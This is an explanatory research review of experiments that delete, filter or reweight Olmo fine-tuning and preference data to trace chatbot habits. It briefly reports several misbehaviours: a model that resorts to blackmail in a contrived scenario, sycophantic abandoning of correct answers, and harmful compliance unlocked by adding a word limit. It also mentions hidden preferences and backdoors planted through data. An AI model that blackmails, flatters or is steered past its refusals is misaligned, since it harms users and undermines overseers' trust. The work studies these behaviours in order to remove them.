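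There is no such answer key for the habits a chatbot picks up from a developer's real data. Most of the evidence on these habits comes from the fully open Olmo models, and much of it concerns SFT. That focus is sensible because Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, rather than from stages such as reinforcement learning.

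### Deleting the examples behind seven habits

Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on about 25,000 SFT examples, keeping each category's share of the data. They picked seven behaviors that the fine-tuned model showed more than the starting model: heavy use of bold type and other formatting, arguing both sides, citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaning liberal, siding with the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere. For each behavior, a judge model scored answers to 100 questions.

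Rosser and Lee ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, with a probe, and with a language model that graded every example against the rubric. A fourth ranking compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on each example with how it had shifted them on questions that bring out the behavior. For each ranking, they deleted the top 10 percent (2,500 examples) or 25 percent (6,250), retrained, and compared the result with random deletion.

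Targeted deletion reduced refusal, but for the other six behaviors it rarely did better than random deletion. One apparent exception was deleting the examples that the probe selected for ethical frameworks, but the model retrained without them had barely turned into an assistant and scored like the starting model on every other behavior too.

The habit of validating feelings is the most striking case. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples, or 50, contain "valid" along with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Deleting the top tenth of a ranking would have removed all 50 if they had ranked there, but it did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less. For arguing both sides, Rosser and Lee also deleted larger and larger sets of examples using the language model's ranking. The behavior declined, but it declined just as much when they deleted examples at random.

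### Coding data, bold marks and restored refusals

Rosser and Lee also ran three tests that depend less on rankings, or not at all.

They trained the starting model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the habits appeared anyway, including a liberal lean and arguing both sides. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker, and refusal did not rise at all. This test leaves out every ordinary conversation, so a ranking that missed the important ones can't explain the result. The models that wrote the coding answers may still have left subtle traces of the habits in them.

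Removing bold formatting from all the training data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold. The model must therefore have been able to produce bold type before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on text without it did not suppress this behavior.

Filtering can work better on formatting that a later stage adds. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's SFT data and then its DPO data. DPO made the model use more bold type, tables and emoji. When they left formatting tokens out of the DPO training, these rates ended up close to their post-SFT levels. The two results are compatible because this filter only had to prevent an increase.

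Finally, Rosser and Lee tested whether the examples that seemed responsible for refusal could restore it. They added the 25 percent of examples ranked highest by the language model or the probe to the coding data. Refusal returned, to a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10 percent. Such examples, which the deletion test had shown refusal depends on, are therefore also enough to produce it alongside coding data. But they make up a quarter of the corpus, so the test does not narrow the cause to a few examples.

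### How far the planted control goes

To check their rankings, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete.

| Deletion method | Bad examples left | Ordinary examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.9% |
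| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 163 | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge and the probe can find this kind of bad advice. EK-FAC deleted more of it than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment, so it presumably missed more of the examples that contribute most to misalignment.

The control is a weaker check on the size of the deletions, because it removed half of the data while the tests on real habits mostly removed 10 or 25 percent. Deleting 10 percent of the control's mixture would remove 1,200 examples, so even a perfect ranking would leave 4,800 bad examples beside 6,000 ordinary ones. Random deletion left only 2,981 bad examples, in a similar proportion, and the model still gave misaligned answers 13.9 percent of the time. A 10 percent deletion would therefore probably have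 failed in the control too. The failures on real habits are evidence that the habits don't come from a few hundred or a few thousand examples that a judge can recognize, but they don't rule out a source that covers half the corpus.

### Did fine-tuning teach the habits or elicit them?

Rosser and Lee offer two possible explanations for the habits that survived. Fine-tuning may teach them through faint traces spread over nearly all the data. Or the starting model may already contain assistant personas with these habits, and fine-tuning on almost any chat data may bring one out. Training only on coding problems can't show which explanation is right, because the coding answers might contain the traces or might just bring out a persona.

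The second explanation is plausible because Olmo 3 had been trained on a good deal of assistant-like text before Rosser and Lee began. Its midtraining data included instructions, reasoning traces and Tülu 3, an older post-training collection that also supplied material for Olmo 3's SFT set.

The starting model also showed signs of the habits. It often wandered off task, so it could score low on a behavior by failing to answer. Only 14.5 percent of its replies passed as usable assistant answers, compared with 49 percent after the short fine-tuning and 98 percent for the official SFT model. Beginning the model's reasoning with "Okay," or counting only the usable answers generally narrowed the gap between the starting and fine-tuned models, and closed it for some behaviors. A gap remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviors that were weaker after training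 on code.

In another test, the official SFT model's answers were cut off just before the behavior appeared, and the starting model finished them. For most behaviors, it continued much as the SFT model had. The exceptions were validating feelings and refusing, which suggests that SFT did teach those two.

The evidence is less clear when the experiment starts before midtraining. At that point Olmo 3 could hardly act as an assistant. Only 0.6 percent of its replies were usable, and starting them with "Okay," didn't help. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned this checkpoint for four times as long and still got a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits. Deletion worked somewhat better than before, especially for validating feelings, and training on a narrow slice of the data fell further short of the full mixture. The persona explanation predicts both changes if midtraining had built part of the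 persona. But the retrained models that showed less of a habit were often worse assistants in general, so some of deletion's apparent success may reflect damage to the model. Most habits also emerged without midtraining, so they may have been taught by many examples spread across the fine-tuning data, or come from a persona that pretraining had already formed.

Refusal looks taught and removable, validating feelings looks taught but hard to remove, and arguing both sides looks mostly elicited. Rosser and Lee regard this division as a hypothesis.

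### A harmful behavior that deletion did reduce

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a more encouraging result from preference data. It examines a flaw that appeared in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 during DPO. Before DPO, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards it still refused the plain request, but it complied 95 percent of the time when the user added "no more than 50 words". Adding a formatting instruction to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

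The DPO data contained 378,000 pairs of answers. To rank them, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts on which the two versions of the model behaved differently, and compared each training pair with that difference:

score = cos( h(accepted) − h(rejected), average of [h(DPO answer) − h(SFT answer)] )

Here h is the average activation that an answer produces in the SFT model. A pair scores highly if the change in h from its rejected answer to its accepted answer resembles the change that DPO caused. The researchers then altered the data, repeated DPO, and tested the model on 120 harmful requests from real users.

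- Deleting the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 percent.
- Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs reduced them by 78 percent.
- Dropping all pairs that involved any of four source models, out of the twenty that had written the answers, reduced them by 84 percent.

The probe beat the alternatives at 30,000 deletions, though a judge model and a gradient method did better at the smallest size tested. Scoring the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the judge.

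In the highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied. The corpus therefore trained the model both to comply and to refuse, and deletion shifted the balance toward refusal. Swapping labels also trains the model to refuse, so its larger effect is weaker evidence that the model depended on the original pairs. Swapping slightly lowered the model's math score, and both swapping and deletion made it a little more likely to refuse harmless requests.

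This result is closer to Rosser and Lee's than it looks from the main figures, because the one habit Rosser and Lee could remove also involved refusing harmful requests. Such requests form a recognizable category, and the model learns from the data which requests to refuse. Bhalla and colleagues found the same weakness in the newer Olmo 3 preference data. Training on it with DPO made models with 7 to 70 billion parameters more likely to comply with harmful requests, and they traced part of the problem to pairs whose preferred answer complied.

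### Is 8 percent of a corpus a small responsible set?

Deleting the 30,000 pairs, 7.9 percent of the data, left 37 percent of the harmful answers. The pairs therefore count as a small responsible set if that means at most 10 percent of a corpus whose removal at least halves the behavior, but not if removal must eliminate it. Deleting fewer than 30,000 pairs might also halve the behavior.

Whether 8 percent is small in practice depends on whether the pairs have to be deleted or read. A developer can use software to delete 30,000 pairs overnight with little harm to the model, but a person reading one pair a minute would need 500 hours to check them. So the result supports filtering out a category of data, but it doesn't show that someone could find a few examples responsible for the behavior by reading the data.

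The same method failed on another behavior, giving up a correct answer when the user objects. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate of this behavior in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 rose from 12.5 percent after SFT to 31.6 percent after DPO. They ranked the roughly 260,000 preference pairs with the Goodfire probe and deleted up to 60,000 of them (23 percent), but this did not reduce the behavior.

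Almost nothing in the data looks like the behavior. A search turned up only 11 pairs in which a user corrects the assistant on a matter of fact, and in none of them does the preferred answer cave in. Blank and colleagues also drew a planting curve by training on random samples from one half of the data:

| Preference pairs | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
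| Correct answers abandoned | 12.5% | 14.3% | 17.9% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 33.0% |

By interpolation, it takes about 30,000 pairs to get halfway to the official DPO model's rate. The rate is still rising at 100,000 pairs, so the curve doesn't give an N50. Larger samples also meant more training steps. Even so, 30,000 pairs is far more than the number of examples for a backdoor that needs 250 documents.

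About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official model. Blank and colleagues infer that someone could delete more than 70 percent of the corpus and leave the behavior intact. The behavior belongs in the same cell as the patient bakery chatbot's in the table of sufficient and necessary sets, because no set of a few hundred examples is either sufficient or necessary to produce it.

### Sources as the unit of removal

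Blank and colleagues did find a part of the data that mattered, by looking at which models wrote the answers. In one half of the main dataset, the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. In the other half, GPT-4.1 chose among answers from 23 models. Training on the GPT-judged half alone gave a rate of 21.1 percent, an increase less than half as large as the full data's. Training on the Qwen half alone gave a higher rate than training on everything. The halves are equal in size, so size can't explain the difference between them.

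Swapping the two Qwen models' roles pushed the rate down to 0.6 percent, far below the starting level. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on data from different pairs of writers. Let s_C be the rate at which the writer of the preferred answers abandons correct answers, and s_R the rate for the writer of the rejected ones. The quantity ln(s_C/s_R) explained 76 percent of the variation among the trained models. DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the preferred writer from the rejected one, and a difference too small to notice in one pair of answers can add up over 100,000 pairs.

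SFT can pass on traits in a similar way. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* studies two odd traits of Gemini 3 Flash: doubting that the year is 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario. The researchers fine-tuned its base model on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo data. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the original Olmo answers were used. A third trait, expressing distress when users repeatedly call an answer wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the source of the answers.

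They then looked for the prompts that mattered. About 7 percent of prompts had answers that mentioned a date. The model doubted the date when Gemini answered only those prompts, but not when Gemini answered all the others. Prompts that led to role-play, about 5 percent of the total, had the same effect on blackmail. Yet dropping those same prompts from the Gemini data changed almost nothing.

A model trained without the date prompts can still learn the doubt from milder hints elsewhere in the data. Training on replacement answers instead gives the model examples that treat dates as unremarkable. The date prompts are therefore not necessary for the behavior, although a developer could still use them to fix it.

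Testing sources before individual examples has practical advantages. Deleting a whole source removes all the near-duplicates within it, which avoids some of the redundancy that makes smaller deletions ineffective. With twenty sources, an investigator can also drop each in turn and retrain, without relying on any ranking.

If she does use scores, averaging them over a source cancels much of the noise. Suppose examples from one source score 0.1 higher on average, while single scores vary with a standard deviation of 1. The difference is too small to detect in one example, but the average over 10,000 examples has a standard error of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Averaging doesn't help if the ranking is wrong in the same way for every example from that source.

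*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) suggests that categories can matter for a related reason. It points out that developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each with its own purpose, and that models learn accidental correlations between a chunk's features and the behavior it teaches. The paper traces many odd failures to identifiable patterns in the Tülu 3 data. A developer may be able to find and fix a chunk even if it contains thousands of interchangeable examples.

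The figure of 84 percent for OLMo 2 needs care, however, because removing sources can delete much of the data. Goodfire's researchers dropped every pair in which one of the four models had written either answer. If all twenty models had contributed equally, this would delete 1 − (16/20 × 15/19), or about 37 percent, of the data. That is about 140,000 pairs, nearly five times as many as the deletion that achieved 63 percent. A fair comparison would delete four random models, or as many random pairs as the researchers dropped. The four ranking methods also each picked a different set of four models, so they did not identify one group as the clear source of the behavior.

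### Reasons for caution

The small scale of Rosser and Lee's runs probably doesn't explain why filtering failed. Their sample was 1 percent of the SFT data. If a habit needs a fixed number of examples, it would be harder to remove at full scale, because deleting 10 percent of the full dataset would leave a hundred times as many examples as deleting 10 percent of the sample. But the full training run might teach distinctions that a short LoRA run teaches only weakly, and those could depend on narrower data.

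The behavior scores are also noisy. If each of 100 answers either showed the behavior or didn't, a rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points, and a difference between two models would have a margin of 14. A deletion that removed a tenth of a habit could easily go unnoticed. Since only half of the fine-tuned model's answers were usable, a change in general competence can also look like a change in a habit. The bold type result particularly needs replication with the starting model prompted in the same chat format, because that model's score depends heavily on whether it answers at all.

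Rankings can fail on this family of models. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) trained models on number lists that carried a hidden preference for an animal. They ranked the lists, split them into ten equal groups and trained a separate model on each. With a good ranking, the preference should weaken from the top group's model to the bottom group's. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the top and bottom groups gave nearly the same result for two of the three animals, whichever method produced the ranking.

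Scoring and masking individual tokens worked better, probably because only a few tokens in each list carried the preference. Hidden preferences in number lists are an unusually hard case, but a behavior that leaves "faint traces spread over nearly all the data" is similar. The check is useful for unplanted behaviors because it doesn't require knowing in advance which examples caused them.

Earlier training can also hide the effect of deleting examples. Bhalla and colleagues found pairs in the Olmo 3 preference data that rewarded fan fiction on questionable themes. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind Olmo, mentions a cluster of stories about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. Bhalla and colleagues filtered out examples of this fiction before DPO, but DPO still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of the same kind in the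 SFT data. Other fiction in the preference data may have strengthened what the model had already learned from SFT.

### What to run next

An investigator who finds an unwanted habit in a model with open data can run some useful tests without retraining. She can begin the base model's answers with "Okay," and have it continue answers cut off just before the habit appears. She can also test the models that wrote the training data, since their behavior may point to a source.

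The next step is nine short training runs: three on the full data, three on coding problems alone, and three on another narrow slice unrelated to the habit. The results help decide what to do after that.

| Early results | Example | Next tests | Further runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base model shows the habit, and narrow data bring it out | Arguing both sides | Repeat the nine runs from an earlier checkpoint, then add 100, 400 or 1,600 counterexamples to the full data | 18 |
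| The habit appears only with a recognizable category of data | Refusing harmful requests | Delete 1, 5 and 20 percent by ranking and at random, then add the top 20 percent to the coding data | 21 |
| The models that wrote the data differ in the habit | Abandoning correct answers | Drop each of 20 sources once, recheck the four largest effects, then replace the answers from the worst source | 43 |
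| The base model lacks the habit, but deletion doesn't remove it | Validating feelings | Delete all examples about feelings, replace their answers, or delete as many at random, then try to remove planted habits of three sizes | 27 |

These totals assume three seeds per condition, except in the first pass over the twenty sources. Rechecking four sources takes two more runs per source, plus three random deletions of the same size for each. The planted habits might use 50, 500 and 5,000 examples, with three runs before deletion and three after at each size.

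For an elicited habit, deleting more SFT data is mostly wasted effort. Testing the earlier checkpoint can show whether midtraining supplied the habit, and training on the counterexamples can show how much data it takes to override it. For a category such as refusal, deletions of several sizes are worth running because they can give an upper bound on the size of the responsible set. The investigator should check the model's usefulness in every run, or she may mistake general damage to the model for removal of the behavior.

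When testing data sources, the main risk is that several produce the same habit. Dropping any one would then change little, so the researcher would have to drop them in groups or replace their answers. For a habit like validating feelings, she needs the planted controls, which help distinguish a bad ranking from a cause spread across many examples.

Three seeds are enough to detect only large effects. If runs on the same data vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the averages of two sets of three runs have to differ by more than about 11 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. For smaller effects, it's better to drop some conditions and run the important ones with more seeds. At the scale of Rosser and Lee's experiments, where one removal curve took a little over two hours, all of this takes only days. Preference training on hundreds of thousands of pairs takes more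 compute, so there it makes sense to screen deletions with short runs and repeat only the most promising one, with its random baseline, on the full dataset.
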